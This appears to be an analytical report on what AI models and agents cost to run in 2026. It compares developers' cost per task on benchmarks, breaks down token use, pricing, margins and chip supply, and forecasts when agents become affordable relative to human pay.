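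The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), built by the researcher Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, tests agents on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. It uses shared scaffolds and records every run's cost. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), its first 21,730 runs, on nine models, cost about $40,000. Two of its comparisons point in different directions:

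- Online Mind2Web consists of 300 tasks on websites. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40% of them for $1,577, and GPT-5 completed 42% for $171. Anthropic's model cost nine times as much.
- On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, OpenAI's o3 at medium effort got 28.5% right for $2,828. Another agent got 57.6% right for $1,686, so a correct answer from o3 cost about 3.4 times as much.

Neither pair isolates the developer's effect on cost, though. On Mind2Web, Sonnet 4 ran on a scaffold called Browser-Use and GPT-5 on one called SeeAct, so some of the ninefold gap may come from the software around the model. The Exgentic project spent $22,000 testing different agent configurations and found that costs varied 33-fold on identical tasks, and that the choice of scaffold was a major cause. HAL's shared scaffolds make its costs more comparable than most, but only between runs that used the same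 scaffold.

HAL's results are also old. By April 2026 it had paused evaluations of new models to work on measuring reliability, so its results can't show whether the cost gaps among late-2026 models also appear on its tasks.

On machine-learning tasks, *WeirdML* ran o3-pro, GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Opus only twice per task because they cost so much, and it left out o1-pro as too expensive. All of these except Claude 4 Opus are OpenAI models, so OpenAI sold some of the most expensive models of their time. But the models weren't matched by score, so they don't show what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for equal results.

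These benchmarks support the claim that in 2026, at the top of Artificial Analysis' indexes, an equal score cost more from Anthropic than from OpenAI. They don't support a general ranking of developers by cost, because Google's position changes from one benchmark to another and the wasteful run on GAIA was OpenAI's.

### Who is on the efficient frontier?

In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the low-cost and mid-cost parts of the frontier on GPQA-Diamond, and closed models made up the most accurate part. Gundlach and colleagues contrasted this with earlier research that compared only top scores and put open-weight models a year behind the best closed ones. A buyer who also considered cost would often have chosen an open-weight model.

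The pattern lasted into the summer of 2026 on the Intelligence Index. In the chart Willison reproduced, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 was alone at the cheap end of the frontier. Models with similar or lower scores cost about ten times as much, and the models that beat it cost $0.40 to $3 per task.

In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Z.AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on the frontier of score against cost. By 17 November, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta remained, and most of the models on the frontier were OpenAI's. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, the companies behind the leading open-weight models, had no models on it, even at the cheap end.

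Part of the change came from the test itself. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 in late October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points, though Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights. Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the index. If developers of open-weight models had trained more heavily towards public tests, the switch to private material would lower their models' scores, but harder and longer tasks could also lower them.

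A model drops off the frontier as soon as a rival matches its score for a cent less, so a company with no models on the frontier may still be very close to it. The chart also doesn't account for buyers who want to run a model on their own machines, for whom an open-weight model can be the right choice.

In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* compared costs on Artificial Analysis' strategy and operations index. Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro but cost over 100 times as much, at $3.48 per task compared with $0.03. These figures show how much buyers pay for a higher score at the most expensive end of the frontier, rather than how much developers differ in cost for the same score.

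### Differences within one company

Cost can vary more between one company's products than between companies. Each ratio below comes from one version of the index, except those in the Haiku and Opus rows, which may span versions 5.0 and 5.0.1.

| What changes | Cheaper option | More expensive option | Scores | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | GPT-6 Astra, lowest | GPT-6 Astra, highest | 43 and 57 | 4.4 |
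| Effort | Claude Fable 5.1, lowest | Claude Fable 5.1, highest | 38 and 49 | 2.9 |
| Product | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 52 and 53 | 4.5 |
| Product | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 and 59 | 5.0 |
| Product | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 34.5 and 65 | About 106 |
| Company | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 and 53 | 2.3 |
| Company | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57 and 58 | 1.6 |

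In late September, Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.72 per task for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored one point higher. Fable 5.1 tied with Astra and cost $7.63 per task. That is 10.6 times the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol, but only part of the gap is between developers. Fable 5.1 cost 2.3 times as much as Astra, the other company's top model, and Astra cost 4.5 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also from OpenAI.

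Costs also differ between Anthropic's own models. On AA-Briefcase, Opus 5 beat Fable 5 even below maximum effort, and Opus 5's second-highest effort setting cost $14.26 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

Some products are poor value next to others from the same company. In July, OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol, Terra and Luna. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of Terra, the middle size, some setting of Sol or Luna either scored higher at no extra cost or scored the same for less.

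GPT-6 Astra scored 55 at both its second- and third-highest effort settings. On HAL's benchmarks, raising the reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. Most published rankings compare companies' models at their highest settings, so the costs being compared can include spending that didn't improve the score.

### When the cheaper attempt is the more expensive success

Checking costs favour the more reliable model, so they can reverse which of two models costs less per success. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 costs $0.028 per attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $1.04. For illustration, the table uses their index scores as success rates of 50% and 59% on a company's tasks, although the scores aren't really success rates. It also assumes that retries are independent and that a person earning $60 an hour checks every attempt. The table adds the cost of checking to the cost of each attempt,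 then divides by the success rate.

| Time to check one attempt | Cost of checking | DeepSeek V4 Flash, per success | GPT-5.6 Sol, per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.06 | $1.76 |
| 5 minutes | $5 | $10.06 | $10.24 |
| 10 minutes | $10 | $20.06 | $18.71 |
| 30 minutes | $30 | $60.06 | $52.61 |

DeepSeek's model and Sol cost the same per success, including checking, when checking each attempt costs about $5.60. With a ten-minute check, DeepSeek's model costs 7% more per success, even though each attempt costs one thirty-seventh as much before checking, because it needs two checks per success and Sol needs about 1.7. As checking gets more expensive, the difference approaches 18%, because Sol's success rate is 18% higher.

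Even without checking costs, we can expect the order to reverse only rarely for models this far apart in price. DeepSeek's model would have to succeed on fewer than 1.6% of the tasks before each of its successes cost more than each of Sol's.

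## Are the cost differences between developers structural or incidental?

Most of the cost gap between Anthropic and OpenAI that public data can explain is incidental. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's models cost more per task because they used roughly three to four times as many tokens as OpenAI's. Both companies have changed their models' token use by a factor of two or three in a single release. One of them may also have a lasting advantage in computing costs, but outsiders can't tell because neither publishes what it costs to run a given model.

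A cost gap is structural if it lasts across releases and depends on something rivals can't copy quickly, such as chips, serving scale or training methods. It is incidental if it comes from pricing, effort settings, wordy outputs, the scaffold or an evaluator's assumptions. A buyer can wait out an incidental gap, or sometimes remove it by changing a setting.

### The parts of a cost gap

The cost of a task is the number of tokens times the price per token, and the price has three parts:

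price per token = computation per token × cost of computation × markup

The markup is the price of a token divided by the developer's cost of serving it. Accountants usually express it as a gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the service. The markup equals 1 / (1 − gross margin), so a 50% margin is a markup of 2 and an 80% margin is a markup of 5.

Developers can trade some of these parts against each other. For example, a larger model needs more computation per token but may need fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that models have been getting better at reasoning within a single pass through the network, which could replace some of their long written reasoning but may require larger models.

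Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are convenient to compare because they tied on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and had nearly the same list prices.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 53 | 53 |
| Cost per task | $7.63 | $3.26 |
| Input, per million tokens | $10 | $10 |
| Output, per million tokens | $50 | $50 |
| Cache reads, per million tokens | $0.25 | $1.00 |

Fable 5.1 cost 2.3 times as much per task, although none of these prices was higher than Astra's. To estimate how many more tokens it used, we can price its tokens at Astra's rates. On an earlier version of the index, Fable 5.1 would have cost 37% more with cache reads at $1.00. The same adjustment here raises its cost from $7.63 to about $10.47, which is 3.2 times Astra's cost. The gap then splits into

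2.3 = 0.73 (price per token) × 3.2 (token use)

The 3.2 is approximate. Version 4.3 has longer tasks, which probably involve more cache reads, and that would make the true figure higher. But Anthropic charges $12.50 per million tokens to store input in the cache, which is more than its normal input price. If OpenAI has no such surcharge, token use accounts for a smaller factor, but still at least 2.8.

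Claude Opus 5.5 shows the same pattern more strongly. It scored one point more than Astra on version 5.0 and cost 1.6 times as much per task. Yet *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, lists Opus 5.5 at $4 for input and $20 for output, 60% below Astra's prices. If its cached tokens were also at least 60% cheaper than Astra's, it must have used about four times as many tokens.

Anthropic's highest effort settings don't explain the difference, because Fable 5.1 also cost more than Astra for the same score at lower settings.

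Public data aren't enough to split the price in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how large their models are, so outsiders can't calculate the computation per token. Fable 5.1's lower price could come from a smaller model, cheaper computing or a lower markup.

### Has the order of developers lasted?

OpenAI's reasoning models looked far more expensive than the others in the 2025 METR chart that Ord used. He suspected their actual prices were lower, but correcting for this would not have changed the ranking. At its cheapest, o3 cost 100 times as much per hour of human work as Claude Sonnet 3.5, so a fivefold correction would still leave a 20-fold gap. But Sonnet 3.5 was not a reasoning model, so part of that gap was due to the type of model rather than the company.

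By November 2025, the order had reversed on the Intelligence Index. In 2026, Anthropic's models cost more than the other company's whenever their scores on the index were similar. This gap lasted through a year of frequent releases, so it meets the test of persistence.

However, the reasons for the gap seem to have changed. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis compared models by score and output tokens. Fable 5.1 had an effort setting that matched or beat, on both measures, every rival that scored above GPT-5.6 Sol's medium setting. Anthropic's model used the fewest output tokens at the top of the index, but its output cost $50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Sol. Later that month, OpenAI released Astra, which had the same input and output prices as Anthropic's model but used far fewer tokens. An agent's bill also includes input, and Fable 5.1 may already have been using more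 of it than its rivals. Even so, if OpenAI's advantage came from a lasting lead in one technology, it would probably not take the form of a low price in the summer and low token use in the autumn.

Commercial strategy can keep companies in the same order by cost even as the causes of the differences change. Sacra says OpenAI competes for developers through aggressive price cuts. In one week of August, OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked third by tokens processed on the marketplace OpenRouter, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third despite its higher cost per task. A company has less reason to make its models concise if its customers accept large bills.

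No other ranking of developers has lasted as well: DeepSeek dropped off the efficient frontier within months, and Google's position depends on the benchmark.

### How much can the scaffold add?

A scaffold can change the cost of a task by more than the usual gap between companies, even if the model stays the same. The main reason is that agents keep rereading their history. If each turn adds n tokens, the total input after k turns is

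n × k × (k + 1) / 2

so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the input. With 2,000 tokens per turn, an agent that takes 25 turns reads 650,000 tokens and one that takes 50 turns reads 2.55 million.

Caching makes the scaffold even more important. A server can reuse stored input only if the beginning of the text is unchanged, so a scaffold that edits the start of the history at every turn loses the discount. If the 50-turn agent runs on Fable 5.1 with a working cache, storing 100,000 new tokens costs $1.25 and rereading 2.45 million costs $0.61, for a total of $1.86. Without the cache, the same input costs $25.50, almost 14 times as much.

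Real tests have found differences of this size. The most striking example in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* is Exgentic's sweep, in which costs varied 33-fold on identical tasks. The article also cites CLEAR, a study of six leading agents on 300 business tasks, in which the most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient alternatives with comparable performance. An earlier study found that simple agents outperformed elaborate ones on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, at a fiftieth of the cost.

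These figures overstate the typical difference between two scaffolds. The 33-fold spread compares the cheapest configuration with the most expensive, and such a range tends to widen as testers try more configurations. Still, it shows that comparing two companies' models is nearly worthless if the scaffolds differ, as they did for the ninefold gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on Online Mind2Web.

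An evaluator's treatment of caching can mislead in the same way. The article's $2,829 figure for a run of the GAIA benchmark is the cost before caching. Leaving out the caching discount exaggerates the cost of models that reread a lot of input, and would hide Anthropic's low price for cache reads.

The cost gap on the Intelligence Index is more likely to be a difference between models. Artificial Analysis runs all models with the same open-source scaffold, Stirrup, on AA-Briefcase, its set of business projects, and on another test of professional work. A shared scaffold can't explain a cost difference by itself, but it can suit one model better than another, as METR's old and new systems did. To rule this out, testers would have to run both companies' models on several scaffolds and compare the cheapest good result for each. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the models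 of late 2026.

### What one release can change

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, when GPT-5.2 reached o4-mini's score on FrontierMath with about an eighth of the output tokens. Developers can therefore reduce wordiness through training.

Developers can also let token use grow again. Fable 5.2 used about two and a half times as many tokens as Fable 5.1 and scored much higher. Anthropic had already shown that it could make Claude more concise, so it probably decided that the higher score was worth the extra tokens.

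Single releases have also changed cost by more than the usual gap between the two companies. About two months after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score at about 15% of the cost, a nearly sevenfold reduction. A 2.3-fold gap between rivals could therefore close quickly.

But Anthropic had not closed the gap with OpenAI by mid-November. A company that shortens one model's reasoning may still be unable to match a rival's token use without lowering its score, and the rival keeps improving too. If Anthropic's next few releases still need three times as many tokens as OpenAI's for the same score on a shared scaffold, a difference in training methods would become the more likely explanation. Such a gap could be structural even though each company can adjust its own models.

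### What prices reveal about the cost of serving

Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing shows that its prices can be several times what it costs to serve customers. In the first half of the year, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that most of the computing went to research and less than a third to serving customers. Serving therefore took less than $3 billion of computing, or about 18 cents per dollar of revenue.

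This calculation fits the much-quoted margin in the title of Palazzolo's article, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, which implies a cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue. For the first half, that is $2.4 billion, or 27% of the computing bill. Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had put the gross margin at about 44%. Counting all of the first half's computing, including research, as a cost of serving customers gives nearly the same figure, 45%. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's margin may therefore be about which computing to count.

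Epoch AI compiled similar figures for 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and share-offering documents for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Computing to serve customers | Cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | 60 cents |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Less than $3.0 billion | Less than about 18 cents |
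| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | 72 cents |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | 33 cents |

If the two rows for Anthropic are comparable, its markup rose from about 1.7 to more than 5 within a year. Some of the change may come from accounting, since the 2025 figure comes from a reported margin and the 2026 figure from an estimate of how the computing bill is divided. Margins are hard to predict even for the companies themselves. Muppidi reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that both companies' forecasts were wrong.

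The figures also weaken the argument that investors are paying for cheap tokens. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, but the loss includes research spending and $2 billion of charges for a donation programme. A company can make a large profit on every token it sells and still lose money because it spends so much developing the next model.

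Not all customers pay list prices. Subscribers, who pay a flat monthly fee, brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also discounts work that can wait. When customers buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the developer shares the revenue with the cloud company, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. So a developer can earn different amounts from the same list price, depending on how the customer buys.

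OpenAI's accounts are less informative about individual prices. Its 2025 figures come from press reports, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users that year. If the payments to Microsoft followed the same split, serving users cost very roughly 60 cents per dollar of revenue, close to Anthropic's figure for 2025. That includes the cost of serving ChatGPT's free users, so OpenAI's margin on tokens sold at list price was probably higher.

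Open-weight models are the best check on prices because independent hosts compete to serve them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and its hosts include the US company Fireworks. In July, K3's cost per task and score were both slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's. If competition held K3's price near its cost, the price estimates what K3 cost to serve, but it doesn't show whether Sol was about as expensive to serve or was more efficient and earned OpenAI a good margin.

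A low price from a host may also be temporary. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) points out that a price cut has to come from better hardware, fuller use of it, or the seller's margin. A buyer who sees only the price can't tell whether the model is more efficient or the seller is subsidizing it.

### Google's chips

Google is the developer most likely to have a structural cost advantage. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres, so it doesn't pay another chip designer's profit margin. A rival would need years to build the same capability. Anthropic has started and has a custom-chip team of 15 people, according to Sacra.

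Google's cost advantage from designing its own chips is limited. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that servers make up 60% of the lifetime cost of a large AI data centre. Even if Google's servers cost half as much as its rivals' for the same performance and power use, its total cost would be only 30% lower. A company that designs its own chips also still has to pay for memory, which Epoch AI estimates is 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

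Google also rents out its hardware. Anthropic has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud and has a separate agreement to lease Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic gets much of the benefit of the hardware but pays Google's profit margin on top of the cost. If Google earned a 30% margin on the rent, Anthropic would pay about 1.4 times Google's cost for the same computing.

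Buyers have not clearly seen lower costs from Google's hardware. Google had no model on the Intelligence Index's cost frontier in November 2025, and Gemini 4 Carbon was not on it a year later. Google may be keeping the savings as profit, or its models may need more computation for the same score. The hardware advantage could be real in either case, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's models cost less for their scores while running mostly on hardware bought or rented from others.

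### Scarce capacity and serving scale

Access to computing also affects cost, particularly during a shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not enough to meet demand. By June, demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A company that reserved capacity early pays less than one that has to buy it at short notice.

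In the third quarter of 2026, short-term deals accounted for $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing bill. Rijo quotes the company's explanation that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under multi-year contracts. Anthropic didn't disclose the premium, but if short-term capacity cost twice as much, buying it all under long contracts would have cut the bill by about a quarter. That cost disadvantage would be substantial, but much smaller than the threefold difference in token use.

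The cost differences may be temporary. Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, and its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that in December 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The error ranges overlap, so differences in capacity are not an obvious source of large cost gaps.

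Scale helps in another way. For every token a model generates, the hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory. PitchBook explains that providers process many customers' requests together, so that one reading serves all of them. If reading the parameters once costs W, a batch holds n requests and each request adds its own cost k, then

cost per token = W / n + k

With invented values of 100 for W and 2 for k, the cost per token is 12 in a batch of 10 requests, 3 in a batch of 100 and 2.1 in a batch of 1,000. A small host that can't fill its batches therefore has a much higher cost per token. Anthropic and OpenAI both have enough customers for their popular models that larger batches would barely lower their costs, so serving scale probably gives them a cost advantage over small hosts but not over each other.

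### Low-cost Chinese designs

DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers have published models that cost very little to run. Efficient design can greatly reduce computation per token. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. The open models are generally less capable, so this comparison overstates what a buyer would save at an equal score.

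Thin margins don't explain the low prices in general. In 2025, MiniMax spent more on computing per dollar of revenue than Anthropic did, but Z.ai spent less. These companies also sell other services, such as software projects for businesses, so the ratios are only a rough guide to what they earn on each token.

The cost advantage is real, but publishing a model makes it hard to keep. Any host can run DeepSeek's model, and any developer can study its design. Sacra gives the example of the company behind the code editor Cursor, which built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cheap open-weight models are therefore more a lasting benefit to buyers than a structural advantage for their developers. A developer could keep an advantage by producing better designs faster than others copy them, but the absence of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai from the frontier in November is evidence that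 they have not yet done so.

### How far unknown margins could change the picture

The 2.3-fold gap in what customers pay for Fable 5.1 and Astra is the product of a factor of about 3.2 for token use and 0.73 for the price per token. The evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic's model uses more tokens because of the company's choices or because of weaker training methods, or why the prices per token differ. The markup alone could be large enough to reverse the order, so that the model that costs customers more costs its developer less. The table shows the gap in what the companies themselves would spend, calculated by dividing the 2.3-fold gap by different assumed markups.

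| Assumed margin on Fable 5.1 | Assumed margin on Astra | Markup on Fable 5.1 relative to Astra | Cost of serving a task, Fable 5.1 relative to Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 85% | 50% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 85% | 0.3 | 7.8 |

In the second row, Anthropic's model is cheaper to run, although customers pay more than twice as much for it. In the third, it costs Anthropic almost eight times as much to run as Astra costs OpenAI. Company-wide margins can't rule out either case, because a developer may earn far more on one model than on another. Which case is true matters for how far each company could cut its prices, but not for what buyers will pay next month.

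## What does this imply for forecasts?

A forecast of AI's effects needs two dates for each capability: when a model can first do the job, and when using it becomes worth the money. METR's time-horizon trend concerns the first date, because METR lets its agents spend as much as helps them. The wait between the two is

delay in years = ln(first cost / budget) / ln(yearly factor of cost decline)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the budget is the most a buyer would pay. The formula comes from dividing the first cost by the yearly factor, once for each year, until the result equals the budget. If the first cost is already below the budget, there is no wait.

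In Epoch AI's reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain gave the example of a first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The table shows how long two buyers would wait at different rates of decline.

| Yearly factor of cost decline | Wait if the job is worth $500 | Wait if it is worth $5,000 |
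|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 13 | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |

Denain estimated a factor of 5 to 10, and Roodman and Bye later reported an average of 13. The threefold row is a cautious case for agents. Researchers have hardly measured what agents cost at a fixed level of ability.

The decline slows over time, however. Roodman and Bye's yearly factor drops from 75 to 4.7 over two years. If it slows evenly between those points and then stays at 4.7, the first hundredfold fall takes about 1.4 years and the second about 2.8 years. A constant factor of 13 gives 1.8 years for each, so it overstates short waits and understates long ones.

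### When does the wait get longer?

The wait grows from one capability to the next if first costs rise faster than budgets. For work that people could do instead, the budget is roughly their pay, so what matters is the cost per hour of human-equivalent work:

growth in hourly cost = growth in cost per task / growth in time horizon

Each term is a yearly growth factor, and the task is as long as the model's horizon. The hourly cost rises only if the cost per task grows faster than the horizon.

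A naive forecast can be made by putting the published rates straight into this relation. Horizons have grown about 17-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the record holders' costs rose 3- to 18-fold. Dividing the growth in costs by the growth in horizons gives a yearly change in hourly cost between an 82% fall and a 6% rise. With the 26-fold rate from Artificial Analysis' 2026 record holders, hourly cost would rise by about 50% a year.

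None of these results means much, because the cost figures come from fixed sets of tasks, while the relation needs the cost of a task that gets longer every year. Suppose that a model's cost rises with task length to the power s. If costs on fixed tasks grow by a factor k each year and horizons by a factor h, then

growth in hourly cost = k × h^(s − 1)

Simple division assumes that s is 0, meaning that a long task costs no more than a short one. If cost is instead proportional to length, s is 1 and the horizon cancels out, so hourly cost grows as fast as cost on fixed tasks. With k at 3 and h at 17, hourly cost stays flat when s is about 0.61, meaning that doubling a task's length raises its cost by about half. Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of s for the models of late 2026.

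The benchmarks also cover different tasks, since some of the cost growth was measured on science questions and the horizons mostly on software tasks. The record holders on Artificial Analysis' index also ran at their most expensive settings. A sound comparison takes the cost and the horizon from the same runs, as in Redwood's analysis, where the cost of successful runs near the horizon held steady at about 3% of human pay.

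If hourly cost grew by a factor g each year relative to wages, the wait would lengthen by ln(g) / ln(F) years annually, where F is the yearly factor of cost decline. With g at 3 and F at 13, the wait would grow by about five months per year. The length of task that agents can do affordably would then double about every 127 days, while the headline horizon doubled every 89. This slowdown would begin only once agents cost more than the buyer will pay. If the ratio of agent cost to human pay started at 3% and tripled every year, it would take more than three years to reach 100%.

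### Three forecasts for the next two years

Ord expects practical uses of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. He gave no rate, but his view implies that by late 2028 spending limits will noticeably slow the growth of horizons, and companies will leave the longest tasks to people even though agents can do them. The timing depends on the current ratio. If it reached 12% in 2026, as the jump in frontier costs might suggest, tripling every year would take it to 36% in late 2027 and 108% in late 2028, before counting failures.

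Denain expects each burden to be temporary. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, as he estimates, any score reached today should cost between 1/25 and 1/100 as much in two years. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index at $26.54 per task, so by November 2028 some model should reach that score on the same version of the test for between $0.27 and $1.06 per task. Early evidence supports his view, since GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score two months later at about 15% of the cost. Denain acknowledges that the decline may slow.

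Redwood expects cost to add no delay beyond the wait for the capability itself. Time horizons under Redwood's spending caps doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, and would grow 150 to 250 times longer in two more years at that pace. A 16-hour horizon would become one or two working years. This prediction will be hard to check because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

Redwood argues that companies that choose to spend more on AI relative to human pay would get capabilities earlier than the trend predicts. This holds as long as AI keeps improving at a fixed share of human pay, because the option to spend more can't make a buyer worse off. It would fail if future gains came only from higher spending. Redwood accepts that the first AIs with human-level intelligence may cost more than people, though it expects cheap ones soon afterwards.

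Denain and Ord disagree less than they seem to. A fast fall in cost shortens the wait before an agent with a given capability costs less than a person, but the wait can still lengthen from one capability to the next. Suppose the cost when agents first achieve a capability tripled each year relative to human pay, and the cost of each capability then fell tenfold a year. Once the first cost exceeded human pay, every year of progress would add almost six months to the wait. Ord and Redwood disagree more sharply, about whether the first cost exceeds human pay at all.

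Even Ord's most extreme figure implies a modest wait before AI costs no more than an engineer. He estimated that o3 working at its full horizon costs 290% of an engineer's pay. The formula then gives a wait of five months if costs fall 13-fold a year, or a year if they fall threefold. For ordinary software work, a forecaster can reasonably take the date from METR's trend and add up to a year. For results that depend on enormous spending, such as a record on a hard mathematics test, the initial cost can be a hundred times the budget and the wait can be several years.

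### Is there enough computing capacity?

A buyer can't run even a cheap agent if all the chips are busy. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index of how well chips serve AI agents to calculate the yearly growth rates given earlier, which are 4.6-fold for the world's capacity to run agents and 2.6-fold for its raw computing capacity.

The first figure limits how many tasks the world can run on the best models. If each task needed more than 4.6 times as much capacity each year, that number would have to fall. It could grow only about 1.5-fold a year if the capacity needed per task tripled. By most estimates, frontier costs have risen at least that fast, although part of the rise comes from higher prices rather than more computation. The number of tasks the world could run at last year's level of ability grows much faster, because each one needs less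 computation.

According to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), demand for tokens has been growing faster than supply. In a shortage, companies can keep the savings from better technology as profit, as Anthropic's rising margins suggest it did. The price, which determines how long a buyer waits, then falls more slowly than the cost of serving.

The shortage could turn into a glut within about a year. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) converts projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 into a number of AI chips, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. It uses memory because that component limits how many chips manufacturers can build. The result is 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models. Running day and night, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees,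 while the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model.

These are hours of operation, and an agent's hour can be worth more or less than a person's. Slow data centre construction could also delay the chips' use.

Li and Bye then compared this supply with demand. If only 20% of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If revenue kept growing at its recent fivefold rate, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. To sell all of that 20% for $1 trillion, companies would have to cut prices to between a fifth and two fifths of today's, though they could instead use more of the capacity for research or leave chips idle. A glut would therefore shorten the wait for buyers, and the shortage of 2026 has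 probably lengthened it.

### Can the companies keep paying?

So far, revenue has grown fast enough to support the spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025.

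Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September, but part of that growth came from catching up with and overtaking OpenAI, a gain it can't repeat. Its computing costs are also growing slightly faster than its revenue. They rose from about 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026 to 58% in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

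Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss that quarter must have come from items outside its operations, since its operating loss was $567 million. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) wrongly attributes most of the net loss to computing, which cost $9.9 billion in total. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic can afford its chips.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a better guide. Of the roughly $895 billion total, about $448 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of around $107 billion a year. Its annualised third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, which would have to grow by about 60% to match those payments. That is little compared with its recent growth, but the payments are fixed, while most customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time.

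In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) judged from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Financial strain may appear first at the companies that build the data centres. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding.

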